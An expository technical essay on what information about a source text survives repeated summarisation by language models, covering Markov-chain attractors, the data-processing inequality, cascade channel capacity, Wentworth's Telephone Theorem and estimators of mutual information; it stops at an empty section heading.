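# Measuring whether the endpoint of repeated summarisation depends on its source text

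## Repeated summarisation and the question of what survives

In repeated summarisation, a person or a language model summarises a text, then summarises the summary, and so on, using only the previous output at each step. In closely related tasks, such as repeated paraphrasing, the text often stops changing after a few steps or keeps returning to a handful of forms. The text the process settles on may still contain a good deal of information about the original, or almost none, and one can measure how much.

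Psychologists knew the procedure long before language models existed. In work on serial reproduction published in 1932, Frederic Bartlett tracked stories and pictures as people recreated them from memory. Software agents built on language models now do something similar because a model can read only so much text at once. When the record of a long task nears that limit, the agent replaces it with a summary and works on from there. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how each later summary builds on the previous one, because going back to the full history every time would take a lot of computation. Such an agent also takes in new material between summaries, unlike a pure chain, which takes in only its source.

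Here is an invented chain. The instruction at every step is to summarise the text in at most thirty words.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | At 07:10 on Tuesday the ferry Maren left Holm with 63 passengers. Off Skarv Point one of its two engines failed, and it reached the mainland 50 minutes late. There were no injuries. The operator has cancelled Wednesday's sailings while engineers inspect the fuel pump. |
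| 1 | The ferry Maren lost an engine off Skarv Point on Tuesday and reached the mainland 50 minutes late with 63 passengers, none injured. Wednesday's sailings are off. |
| 2 | A ferry with 63 passengers arrived 50 minutes late on Tuesday after an engine failed. There were no injuries. |
| 3 | A ferry arrived late after an engine failure, but there were no injuries. |
| 4 | A ferry arrived late after an engine failure, with no injuries. |
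| 5 | A ferry arrived late after an engine failure, with no injuries. |

The second step drops the ship's name, and the third drops the numbers. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a work on memory for language models, real summaries lose details in much the same order, dropping specific values, edge cases and exceptions first and keeping broad generalisations. A report about a different ferry, on a different day, with 212 people on board, could easily end in the same sentence, though a report about a school's budget presumably would not.

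Most research on summarisation studies a single step. For example, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) treats a good summary as one that is short (low rate) and keeps the main ideas of the original (low distortion). In repeated summarisation, the model receives the original only at the first step, and each later step summarises the previous summary. Every later summary can be faithful to its own input while the final one differs greatly from the original.

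### From one step to the long run

A summariser is more than a model. It consists of the model, the prompt, the length limit and the decoding settings, which govern how the model's probabilities turn into words. Change any one of them and the result is a different summariser. One step is then a draw from

P(next text | current text),

the probability of each possible next text given the present one. Write X₀ for the source, X₁ for the first summary, and so on up to X_T, where T is the horizon, the number of steps in the run. The text at the horizon is the endpoint. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, set up repeated rephrasing and translation in this way. The same P applies at every step and nothing else passes between steps, so the sequence is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. *Lost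 Before Translation* (2026) uses the same design with a fixed instruction, so that any pattern in the texts must come from the repetition itself.

Small changes to the design can affect how much the endpoint depends on its source. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times, and they supplied the paper's title at every step. The endpoints could hardly become completely independent of their sources, because the title gave the model part of the source each time.

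The long-run behaviour of a chain of summaries depends heavily on decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token (a word or a piece of one) at each position, so a given input always produces the same output, apart from small variations that hardware can introduce. A length limit makes the number of possible texts finite, so a deterministic chain must eventually repeat a text, and from then on it repeats the same loop forever. If the loop contains a single text, that text is a fixed point, as in the ferry chain. A longer loop is called a cycle.

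Geng and colleagues give an example from a rephrasing experiment in which two models started from the same sentence and ended in different cycles. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama-3.1-8B settled into alternating between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found such two-step cycles across eight models in fifteen rounds of paraphrasing. They tie the pattern to invertible tasks, meaning tasks where the input can be reconstructed from the output. Paraphrasing is invertible because the original sentence is also a paraphrase of the new one. Summarising is not. Nobody can tell from the last line of the ferry chain that there were 63 passengers, so the result transfers poorly to the early steps, where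 most of the cutting happens. Once a text is about as short as the summariser will make it, though, a further summary is little more than a paraphrase, and two-step cycles become plausible again.

Under sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so one input can lead to many outputs. A text is then a strict fixed point only if the model returns it unchanged with probability one. The distribution over texts may still settle. In that case the wording keeps changing from step to step, but the probability of finding the chain at any particular text stays the same. A stable distribution assigns all its probability to one or more recurrent classes, which are sets of texts that the chain cannot leave and whose members it keeps revisiting. If there are several such classes, the source can influence which one the chain enters.

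The experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that when revision involves randomness, a chain can return a text unchanged and still alter it later. At the default temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is), 94% of their 50 chains returned an abstract unchanged at some point, which they count as reaching an exact fixed point, but only 56% did so at the tenth revision. At least 19 chains therefore changed the text again after reaching a fixed point. At temperature zero, where decoding should be deterministic, all 50 chains returned the text unchanged at some step, but 8% changed it at the last one, which a strictly deterministic reviser could not do after reaching a fixed point.

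An attractor is a fixed point, a cycle or a small set of texts that chains enter and then stay in. Its basin of attraction is the set of sources whose chains end there. When outputs are sampled, a source belongs to a basin only with a certain probability. Wang and colleagues tried to break the cycles in paraphrase chains by editing 5% of the text after each round, but the cycles weakened without disappearing. On their scale, where 1 means that every text exactly matches the one two steps earlier, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, and moving words around lowered it to 0.62.

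### Why anyone would want to know

Part of the interest in this question comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed with AI alignment in mind, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He describes an abstraction as a summary of the information from some part of the world that is relevant "far away" from it. The first half of the hypothesis is that this information is low-dimensional, so a few quantities can capture it even though a full description of that part of the world would need a vast number. The second half is that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, arrive at roughly the same summaries. Erik, Leon and Lawrence illustrate the idea in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research, with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon obscures the movement of each hair on the cat, so the mouse has no use for that information, but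 the cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and to almost anything else nearby.

If that is right, a chain of summaries might be an easy way to look for abstractions. Each step discards information, and whatever is left when the discarding stops could be the part that many minds would have kept. Repeated summarisation also resembles one of Wentworth's mathematical definitions, which picks out redundant information, present in many parts of a system at once, by repeatedly redrawing the parts and seeing what persists. Erik and colleagues point out that this is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique that redraws one variable at a time given all the others. Information that many parts share takes a very long time to disappear under such redrawing. Erik and colleagues also list among the hypothesis's claims that the abstractions in actual use are roughly discrete,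 with gaps between them. A summariser with a modest number of well-separated attractors would be consistent with that claim.

The analogy is weakest where it matters most, because Gibbs sampling redraws each part from the probabilities of the system under study, whereas a language model redraws the text from its own probabilities. A stable summary may therefore reveal only the summariser's habits, the topics and phrases it produces most readily whatever the source text. Psychologists have used the same effect deliberately. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) explains that such chains can expose participants' inductive biases, the leanings they bring to a task before seeing any data. In chains of language models, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied how attractors in properties such as toxicity and length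 vary with the initial text, the instructions and the model. Both the source and the summariser can affect the result.

Whether different minds converge is unsettled. Erik and colleagues call the evidence from neural networks mixed. Separately trained image-recognition networks often develop similar internal structures, but Erik and colleagues also cite an experiment in which networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data learned different representations. This evidence is about networks' internal representations, not the summaries they write, so whether summaries converge remains an open question until someone measures it.

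### Bits of source in the endpoint

The measurement needs two ideas from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it. For an outcome X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has none, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81. Mutual information is the amount by which one's uncertainty about one thing falls, on average, on learning another:

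I(source; endpoint) = H(source) − H(source | endpoint),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the source that remains once the endpoint is known.

Suppose a fair coin picks the source, with heads for the ferry report and tails for one about a school's budget, and someone who did not see the toss receives only the endpoint. The mutual information between the toss and the endpoint is 1 bit if each report always ends in its own sentence, because the endpoint then reveals the toss, and zero if both always end in the same sentence. If the two reports are so alike that each ends in its own usual sentence three times in four and in the other's the rest of the time, the recipient can guess the toss correctly 75% of the time. The mutual information is then only about 0.19 bits, because 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the toss remain.

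High entropy in the endpoints does not show that they carry information about the source. A summariser that ignored its input and picked one of two stock sentences at random, with equal probability, would produce endpoints with one bit of entropy and no mutual information with the source. Mutual information also does not measure accuracy. Suppose the sources were split evenly between ferry reports and budget reports. If every ferry report ended up as "The school is short of money" and every budget report as "A ferry was late", the endpoints would all be wrong but would still carry one bit of information about the source.

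For N equally likely sources, the mutual information between source and endpoint ranges from zero, if all the sources share one endpoint, to log₂ N bits, if each has its own. For sixteen sources the range is 0 to 4 bits, and a deterministic summariser that sorted them into four equal basins would give 2. A much simpler system shows comparable variety. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) followed 96 starting tokens through a map from single tokens to single tokens and sorted language models by whether the outcome was one dominant fixed point, many small basins, or cycles and wandering. Those classes hold only for that map, and the paper warns against applying them to models working under a prompt.

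A chain of revisions can stop changing while its text still depends on the source. In the temperature-zero chains of Wu and colleagues, the first revision altered only about 6% of an abstract on average, and later ones altered far less, so the 50 chains very probably ended in 50 different abstracts. One would expect this, because the prompt instructed the model to preserve all technical content and leave good sentences alone. A prompt for ten-word summaries could produce quite different results.

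A summariser has no single true degree of dependence on its source, because the measured value depends partly on the set of sources. If repeated summarisation reduces sixteen ferry reports to the same sentence about the late ferry, the mutual information between source and endpoint is zero. Replacing eight of them with budget reports that share a different endpoint raises it to 1 bit, even though the summariser is the same.

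The number of steps also matters. Geng and colleagues ran rephrasing chains with sampling for 500 steps, ten times their usual length. Depending on the collection of source texts, the average chain had produced 24 to 31 distinct sentences by step 50 and 104 to 163 by step 500, and about two-thirds or more of the chains were still producing new ones in the last fifty steps. Many chains had therefore not settled by step 50. In theory, if a random chain on finitely many texts can get from any text to any other and does not revisit texts on a fixed cycle, its long-run distribution is the same whatever the source, though reaching it may take far longer than any experiment.

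The measurement also depends on the rule for calling two texts the same. The third and fourth ferry summaries have the same meaning but different wording, so they count as one text only if the rule compares meaning. Wu and colleagues treat a chain as approximately stable when, for two consecutive steps, the edits amount to less than 2% of the text and the word count changes by less than 3%. Geng and colleagues require identical strings. When they moved from sentences to whole paragraphs, exact repeats became uncommon within 50 steps, even though individual sentences kept reappearing. A looser rule merges endpoints, which can lower the true mutual information but never raise it. For example, a rule that merged every text about transport would count a late ferry and a derailed train as the same endpoint.

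## How much information about the source can reach the endpoint

The second summary in the ferry chain no longer contains the ferry's name, Maren. A later summary could contain it again only if the model guessed it, and the model would be just as likely to guess Maren if the ship had had a different name. The data-processing inequality generalises this observation to any chain where each text depends only on the one before it. The mutual information between the source and the current text never increases along such a chain, so the endpoint carries at most as much information about the source as the first summary did.

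### The data-processing inequality

The proof needs one new quantity. Conditional mutual information, written I(A; B | C), is how much A and B reveal about each other to someone who already knows C. By the chain rule of information theory, reading two texts together tells a reader as much about the source as reading one first and then adding the other. For two successive texts in a chain, this gives two ways to write the same total:

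I(X₀; Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁) = I(X₀; Xₜ) + I(X₀; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

I(X₀; Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁) = I(X₀; Xₜ₊₁) + I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁).

The last term of the first line is zero. The summariser made Xₜ₊₁ from Xₜ and some randomness that has nothing to do with the source, so anyone who already has Xₜ learns nothing more about the source from Xₜ₊₁. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(X₀; Xₜ₊₁) = I(X₀; Xₜ) − I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁).

Mutual information is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most I(X₀; Xₜ), which proves the inequality. The subtracted term is the exact loss at that step, meaning the information about the source that a reader who has the new summary would still gain from the old one. The loss can be zero even if every word changes, for example when a reader could always reconstruct the old summary from the new one.

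The same result also follows from a property that Geng and colleagues record for their rephrasing chains. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, cannot increase when both distributions pass through the same random process. Mutual information is the average, over all sources, of the divergence between the distribution of texts that a source can lead to at step t and the distribution that the whole population of sources leads to. None of these divergences can increase as the chain goes on, so their average cannot increase either.

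The inequality requires each step to get information about the source only from the previous step's output. Wu and colleagues supplied the paper's title at every step, so a revision could recover a title word that the previous one had dropped, and information about the source could increase. The same can happen when an agent can reopen its original files between summaries.

A measured value can also rise because the proof applies to the texts themselves, while an experimenter usually sorts them into classes first, and the sequence of classes need not form a Markov chain. Suppose two sources lead to different first summaries, one about a ferry with engine trouble and the other about a ferry carrying a school trip. A rule that sorts by main topic puts both under "ferries", so the measured information about the source is zero. If the second summaries are "A ferry was late" and "A school trip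 ended late", the same rule puts them in different classes, and the measured value rises to one bit. The first summaries also carried that bit, but the rule was too coarse to detect it.

### What is left after many steps

A quantity that never rises and never goes below zero must approach some limit. For a summariser with a length limit and a fixed P, we can say exactly what that limit consists of. The mathematics comes from communication engineering. *On the Capacity of an Infinite Cascade of Channels* (Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti) studies a message that passes through a long line of identical noisy links, and its analysis applies to any chain with finitely many states and the same transition probabilities at every step.

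Each state is either transient or recurrent. A chain eventually leaves the transient states for good and enters a class of recurrent states, which it never leaves. Within that class, randomness gradually erases any trace of where the chain entered, so two chains that entered the same class from very different sources end up with the same probabilities of being at each text.

The exception is a class whose texts the chain visits in a fixed, repeating order. For example, Qwen2.5-7B alternates between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". If these two sentences are the sources, both chains follow the same cycle but are at different sentences at every step. Someone who knows how many steps have passed can therefore tell from the current sentence which source the chain began with, even after a million steps. The chain's position in the cycle relative to the step count is called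 its phase. Treating the whole cycle as one endpoint discards the phase, which here reduces the measured information from one bit to zero.

The limit is therefore

I(source; text at step t) → I(source; recurrent class and phase).

To illustrate the calculation, a deterministic summariser might lead eight equally likely sources to four fixed points. Before summarisation, the uncertainty about the source is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

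| Fixed point | Sources that end there | Probability | Uncertainty left about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| C | 1 | 1/8 | 0 bits |
| D | 1 | 1/8 | 0 bits |

Endpoint A leaves four possible sources, while endpoint C identifies the source exactly. The average remaining uncertainty is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the endpoint retains 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits. Because this summariser is deterministic, the retained information equals the entropy of the endpoints, ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four basins of two sources each would retain 2 bits, so the uneven split loses a quarter of a bit with the same number of endpoints.

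When the summariser samples its output, part of the variety among endpoints comes from chance, and that part has to come off:

I(source; endpoint class) = H(endpoint class) − average over sources of H(endpoint class | source).

Suppose the four sources that used to end at A now end at A half the time and at B half the time, while the other four behave as before. The probability of A falls to 1/4 and that of B rises to 1/2. The entropy of the endpoints is still 1.75 bits, because A and B have swapped probabilities. But half of the sources now have one bit of uncertainty about their own endpoint, an average of 0.5 bits over all eight, so the endpoint carries only 1.25 bits about the source. A count of endpoints, or a full table of their frequencies, would look equally varied in both cases. Measuring this average uncertainty requires several runs from each source, and estimating it from a limited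 number of runs is a separate problem.

Niesen and colleagues also give the formula for the probability that a chain ends in each class. Suppose there is a single transient text, and at each step the chain stays there with probability 0.5, moves into class A with probability 0.3 and moves into class B with probability 0.2. How long the chain stays does not affect which class it enters, so it ends in A with probability 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 and in B with probability 0.4. With many transient texts, the division becomes a matrix inversion, (I − S)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, S holds the probabilities of moving among transient texts and R holds those of moving into the class. These matrices are too large to write out for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁵⁰ texts of thirty tokens. In practice, one runs the chain many times and counts how often it ends in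 each class.

### The capacity of a long cascade

So far the sources have been given in advance. Engineers usually ask instead how much information could get through if someone chose the inputs as well as possible. This maximum is the capacity of the channel, the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. It is an upper bound for every population of sources an experimenter might pick.

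The limiting capacity of an endlessly repeated chain is log₂ D, where D is the sum of the periods of its recurrent classes. A fixed point has a period of one and counts once. A two-step cycle counts twice because its phase can also carry information. A summariser with three fixed points and one two-step cycle therefore has D = 5 and a limiting capacity of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Using one source for each class and phase, all equally likely, achieves this capacity. The summariser in the eight-source example has a capacity of 2 bits, but the eight sources convey only 1.75 bits because half of them lead to the same endpoint.

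Niesen and colleagues then let each intermediate station, or relay, decode the noisy message it receives and send on a clean version of what the sender most likely meant. If the relays may use blocks of any length, they can correct practically all errors, and the whole line carries as much as a single link. *On Capacity of Line Networks* (2007), a longer paper, proves that when every relay must use blocks of a fixed length, the capacity falls as the line grows without end. It falls to the rate of the best zero-error code of that length, which is a set of messages that the channel can never confuse with one another, because a longer line gives even rare errors more chances to occur.

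Their example is a link that flips a bit with some fixed probability p. Either input can produce either output, so any two messages can be confused, whatever the block length, and the limiting capacity is zero. If p is 0.01 and the relays pass on what they receive unchanged, one link carries 0.92 bits, ten carry about 0.56 and a hundred carry about 0.013.

The corresponding test for summaries is whether two texts could ever lead to the same next text. If a report about a ferry and a report about a school always produce different summaries, and so do those summaries in turn, the distinction can last forever. If the two could ever reach a common summary, however unlikely, the distinction will gradually be lost unless something else keeps them apart. The comparison with relays is loose, because engineers design relays to preserve a message and nobody designs a summariser that way. Still, a summariser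 that pulls every ferry report towards one standard sentence does something similar. It removes the details of each report, which may keep the wording from drifting into another topic.

This result depends heavily on the block length being fixed. Niesen and colleagues show that the line can sustain any rate below the capacity of a single link if the block length grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of links. For links that flip bits, the blocks must grow at least that fast. Doubling the number of links therefore adds a fixed amount to the required block length. The nearest equivalent in a chain of summaries would be a length limit that rises as the chain gets longer, which would defeat the purpose of summarising.

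When every step is the same, the capacity approaches its limit exponentially fast. The speed depends on the transition matrix's largest eigenvalue with modulus below 1, which measures how much of the slowest-fading difference between starting points survives each step. In a three-state example from the shorter paper, the chain switches between two states with probability p, and leaves the third with probability t and never returns to it. The capacity eventually shrinks at each step by a factor equal to the larger of 1 − t and (1 − 2p)². With p = 0.2 and t = 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.36. Differences between the first two states fade within a few steps, but a chain that starts in the third state is still there after 50 steps with probability 0.61. One text that the summariser rarely changes can therefore preserve information for much longer than the other texts do.

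These proofs of exponential decay assume identical steps, as in a chain with one summariser throughout, but some real pipelines alternate between models or prompts. *Upper Bound Scalability on Achievable Rates of Batched Codes for Line Networks* (2020) points out that the earlier work left open whether the decay is still exponential when the steps differ. *On Achievable Rates of Line Networks with Generalized Batched Network Coding* (2021) considers lines that mix links that can carry some messages with no risk of error and links that cannot. It argues that capacity then falls with length as if the line contained only the links that cannot. By analogy, adding a deterministic clean-up step between sampled summaries need not speed up the loss, provided that the clean-up doesn't merge texts that need to stay distinct.

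### The Telephone Theorem

In his post *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth considers the same limit in a much wider range of systems. He argues that after many steps information is either conserved almost perfectly or lost completely.

The argument starts from the data-processing inequality. Because the information settles towards a limit, the later steps must lose very little. Wentworth then works out what a step with no loss at all would look like. By the formula for the loss, the old text would add nothing about the source for a reader who had the new one. The two texts would therefore support exactly the same conclusions about the source:

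P(source | Xₜ) = P(source | Xₜ₊₁).

Some feature of the old text must then equal some feature of the new one with probability one, and that shared feature must contain all the surviving information about the source. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In the party game, the length of the original message survives indefinitely only if every player passes on a message of exactly the same length.

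Wentworth's main physical example is a closed box of gas. Collisions soon scramble the positions and speeds of the molecules, and after a long time the only useful facts about the initial state are the conserved ones, such as total energy, number of molecules and volume of the box. He believes most human abstractions are estimates of conserved quantities like these.

The theorem assumes that each stage depends on earlier stages only through the one just before it, and that the initial information is finite. A chain of length-limited summaries meets both conditions. Its conserved quantity is the recurrent class together with the phase, so the analysis by Niesen and colleagues gives a more specific answer for such a chain than the theorem does. In the eight-source example, a reader who sees fixed point A gives each of four sources a probability of one quarter, and further summarising never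 changes these probabilities.

Wentworth himself describes a large loophole, in which information survives indefinitely although nothing is ever conserved exactly. In his example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, each with a small random error, and throws the old one away. They then do the same with each new piece, which gives four pieces, then eight, and so on. The average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, because the errors of more and more pieces cancel out. If each cut has an error with standard deviation σ, the whole collection ends up as informative about the first string as a single measurement with error σ.

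This loophole does not apply to a chain of summaries, because it requires the number of copies to keep growing and a length limit prevents that. With finitely many texts and a fixed P, information about the source can survive forever only in a recurrent class and phase that the chain cannot leave. The loophole is more relevant to a system that writes ever more summaries of the same event and later combines them.

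The published criticisms mostly concern how much the theorem establishes. One commenter on the post calls the mathematics "pretty tautological". On this reading, the theorem makes two claims. The first is that the probabilities one would assign to the sources after reading a text contain all of the text's evidence about the source, which is true by definition. The second is that a quantity that can only go down must eventually level off. The commenter suspects that Wentworth wants something stronger, a way to find meaningful quantities such as temperature or pressure, but sees no method for that in the theorem.

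*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to a review of Wentworth's research, gives a fuller critique. It objects that people, including Wentworth at times, cite the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, although the theorem puts no limit on their size. A summariser that copied its input word for word would satisfy the theorem and conserve everything. The appendix also warns against taking "deterministic" literally. In the string example, the probability that two successive averages are exactly equal is zero at every step, so it does not approach one. Wentworth discusses this in the original post, but the appendix points out that a later summary of his omits it.

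I find no conflict between the critics and the mathematics of chains.

The size of the surviving summary depends on the number of recurrent classes. That number varies with the summariser, so a general theorem can't determine it. Another objection in the appendix matters more for experiments. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many steps, whereas the critics expect the interesting abstractions to appear after a finite number.

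### Why the horizon matters

For many language models, the infinite limit is zero. A model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. If the decoder samples from these probabilities without cutting any off, any text within the length limit could follow any other. A summary of the ferry report could, in principle, be a sentence about the school's budget. The chain then has a single recurrent class with no fixed cycle, so in the limit the probability of each endpoint doesn't depend on the source.

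One can prove this by splitting each step in two. Every possible next text y has some smallest probability m(y) across all current texts, and with full sampling this minimum is always above zero. Let ε be the sum of these minimum probabilities over all y. One step of the summariser is then equivalent to the following procedure. With probability ε, draw the next text from a distribution that ignores the current text entirely. Otherwise, draw it from a distribution that may depend on the current text. As soon as the first option has occurred once, nothing of the source remains. The chance that it has not yet occurred after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ, so

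I(source; Xₜ) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵗ × H(source),

and the right-hand side goes to zero.

For a real summariser, ε may be so small that the bound is of no practical use. Suppose two stock sentences, one about ferries and one about schools, each have a one-in-a-million chance of turning into the other at each step. If each is equally likely to be the source, the text after 50 steps still carries more than 0.999 bits about which one it was. After a million steps, it carries about 0.013 bits. An experiment with a horizon of 50 steps would find two attractors that look permanent and, for practical purposes, are. Any dependence on the source that it detects is established only for those 50 steps, so reports of the result should state the horizon.

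The appendix on Wentworth's work suggests looking for plateaus in the information about the source along the chain, which suits summarisation well. The information might fall quickly while names and numbers disappear, stay near one value for hundreds of steps while the topic stays the same, and fall again when chains begin to switch topics. Measurements at a single horizon cannot distinguish a plateau from a slow decline. Measurements at 10, 50 and 250 steps are more likely to distinguish them, although a long plateau can still look like a true limit.

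Under two common decoding methods, information about the source need not fall to zero in the limit. Under greedy decoding, different fixed points stay separate, apart from hardware variations. Truncated sampling removes the least likely tokens before drawing the next one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give many texts a probability of exactly zero, so there may be several recurrent classes even though the output is random. Neither greedy decoding nor truncated sampling guarantees more than one class, since even a greedy summariser could send every source to the same sentence.

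Geng and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9 for their 500-step rephrasing chains, so the number of recurrent classes in those chains cannot be determined from theory alone. They tried to estimate the transition probabilities. For each chain, they kept the sentences it visited at least five times in the first half, about ten on average, and treated all the others as a single state. In the fitted models, the eigenvalue that determines how fast a chain forgets its starting position was around 0.6 to 0.7, so nearly all memory of that position would be gone within twenty steps. But the models' long-run frequencies predicted the second half of the chains slightly worse than the observed frequencies from the first half did, and Geng and colleagues conclude that the chains had not settled even after 500 steps. Each model also describes only one chain, so it cannot show how long chains from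 different sources would take to mix with one another, and the information in the endpoint depends on that mixing time.

Some information disappears through small losses that add up, without any rare jump between topics. Take a property that varies along a scale, such as formality. Suppose its values before and after each step are jointly normal (Gaussian) with correlation 0.9, and each new value depends on the past only through the previous value. The correlations then multiply, so the correlation with the source after t steps is 0.9ᵗ. The mutual information between two jointly Gaussian quantities with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which gives the following figures.

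| Steps | Correlation with the source | Information about the source (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |

A single step with a correlation of 0.9 would look like good preservation in most evaluations of summaries, but fifty such steps leave nothing that an experiment could detect. With a correlation of 0.99, about 0.33 bits remain after 50 steps, though this also falls to zero with more steps. These results also depend on the assumption about the past. If a text's formality also leaves traces in its vocabulary or subject, a later summary may recover some of it, and the correlations will fall more slowly than the table suggests.

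Better processing between steps can slow such losses. Subramanian, Vellambi and Land (2013), in *Information Loss due to Finite Block Length in a Gaussian Line Network*, allow any encoding and decoding at each node in a line of Gaussian links, with a fixed block length and rate, and still obtain an upper bound on the information that gets through a line of any length. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) describes a simpler strategy for a similar line, in which each relay only checks whether the signal is above or below a threshold and sends its next signal accordingly. With well-chosen thresholds, the information after m links falls in proportion to log log m / log m, far more slowly than in the table. A summariser that rounded every text to either "formal" or "informal" might likewise preserve that coarse distinction long after finer ones were lost. However, the relays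 in that scheme use different thresholds at different places in the line, which a fixed summariser cannot do.

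## Estimating mutual information from a limited number of runs

The formulas so far require the probability of reaching each endpoint from each source. An experimenter has only a limited number of runs, perhaps a few hundred, from which to estimate the mutual information. Three methods suit chains of summaries: counting endpoints in a table, asking a judge to match endpoints to sources, and comparing probabilities from a language model. Counting tends to overestimate the mutual information, matching tends to underestimate it, and comparing probabilities can do either.

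### Counting endpoints in a table

The experimenter runs the chain several times from each source, with fresh randomness for each run, or replicate. They then group the endpoints by a rule that ignores their source and count them in a table with one row per source and one column per group. The entropy of the column totals estimates H(endpoint). The average entropy of the rows estimates H(endpoint | source), the variety that chance alone produces between replicates. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives the estimated mutual information.

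With few runs, this estimate is too high on average. Suppose a summariser ignores its input and ends at one of two stock sentences with equal probability, and the experimenter does two runs from a ferry report and two from a budget report. One time in eight, both ferry runs end in one sentence and both budget runs in the other, so the estimate is one bit. Half the time, one report gives two identical endpoints and the other gives one of each, and the estimate is 0.31 bits. Otherwise it is zero. The average is 0.28 bits, although the true value is zero. Because the estimate can't go below zero, no negative errors cancel the positive ones.

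The underlying cause is that small samples understate entropy, partly because they miss rare outcomes. For K possible outcomes and N observations, *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives an average shortfall of about (K − 1)/(2N) nats. A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to about 1.44 bits. With r sources, c endpoint groups and N runs in total, the shortfall in H(endpoint) is therefore about (c − 1)/(2N). Each row has only N/r runs, so the shortfall in H(endpoint | source) is r times as large. The estimate subtracts too small a number, and the excess is

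r(c − 1)/(2N) − (c − 1)/(2N) = (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N) nats.

For 20 sources and 10 endpoint groups with no true dependence, the formula gives these values:

| Runs in total | Runs per source | Spurious information (nats) | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

With ten groups, the mutual information can be at most 3.3 bits. An estimate from 100 runs would be more than a third of that maximum even if the summariser ignored its input.

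One remedy is to subtract the expected excess, as *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) does. This is reliable only when the runs far outnumber the cells of the table. At five runs per source, most of the 200 cells are empty, but the formula is still roughly right, since the exact average excess is 0.91 nats if the ten groups are equally common. At one run per source, the formula fails. Every row holds a single endpoint and has zero entropy, so the estimate equals the entropy of the column totals, about 2.0 nats on average. Subtracting the formula's 4.3 nats would give −2.2, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative.

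*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows the same failure in measurements on neural networks. Where data were plentiful, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between repeated runs. In the sparsest tables it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed estimates as low as −3.2 bits. Three more elaborate corrections also failed there, but the failure was harder to notice because they produced no negative estimates. Adding runs in proportion to the number of endpoint groups is not enough either. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites a proof by Liam Paninski that, if the sample grows only in proportion to the number of categories, the worst-case error of an entropy estimate never shrinks to zero, with or without the correction.

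The formula also assumes that every source can reach every group, which is unlikely for summaries. If each of the 20 sources can reach only two of the ten groups, the row entropies are underestimated by much less, and the excess from 100 runs is about (20 − 9)/200 = 0.055 nats. Subtracting 0.86 would then remove a large amount of real information.

A shuffled-label test avoids the formula. The experimenter randomly reassigns the endpoints to the sources, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Shuffling removes any real dependence but preserves the row and column totals, so the shuffled tables are as sparse as the real one. If the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the endpoints depend on their sources.

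Suppose two reports have two runs each, and both runs of a report reach the same endpoint, which differs between the reports. The estimated mutual information is a full bit. But there are only six ways to assign the four endpoints to the reports, two each, and two of these give the same perfect split. A result this strong would arise by chance a third of the time. With five runs each, only 2 of 252 assignments (0.8%) give a perfect split. The test needs one endpoint per independent chain, because successive texts from one chain resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the source.

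The test is better at detecting dependence than at measuring it. Where each source reaches only two groups, the shuffled tables would average around 0.9 nats, far above the actual excess of 0.055. Subtracting the shuffled average therefore overcorrects, as the formula does. It is safer to publish the raw estimate beside the shuffled average and to add replicates until the raw estimate stops falling.

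### Matching endpoints to sources

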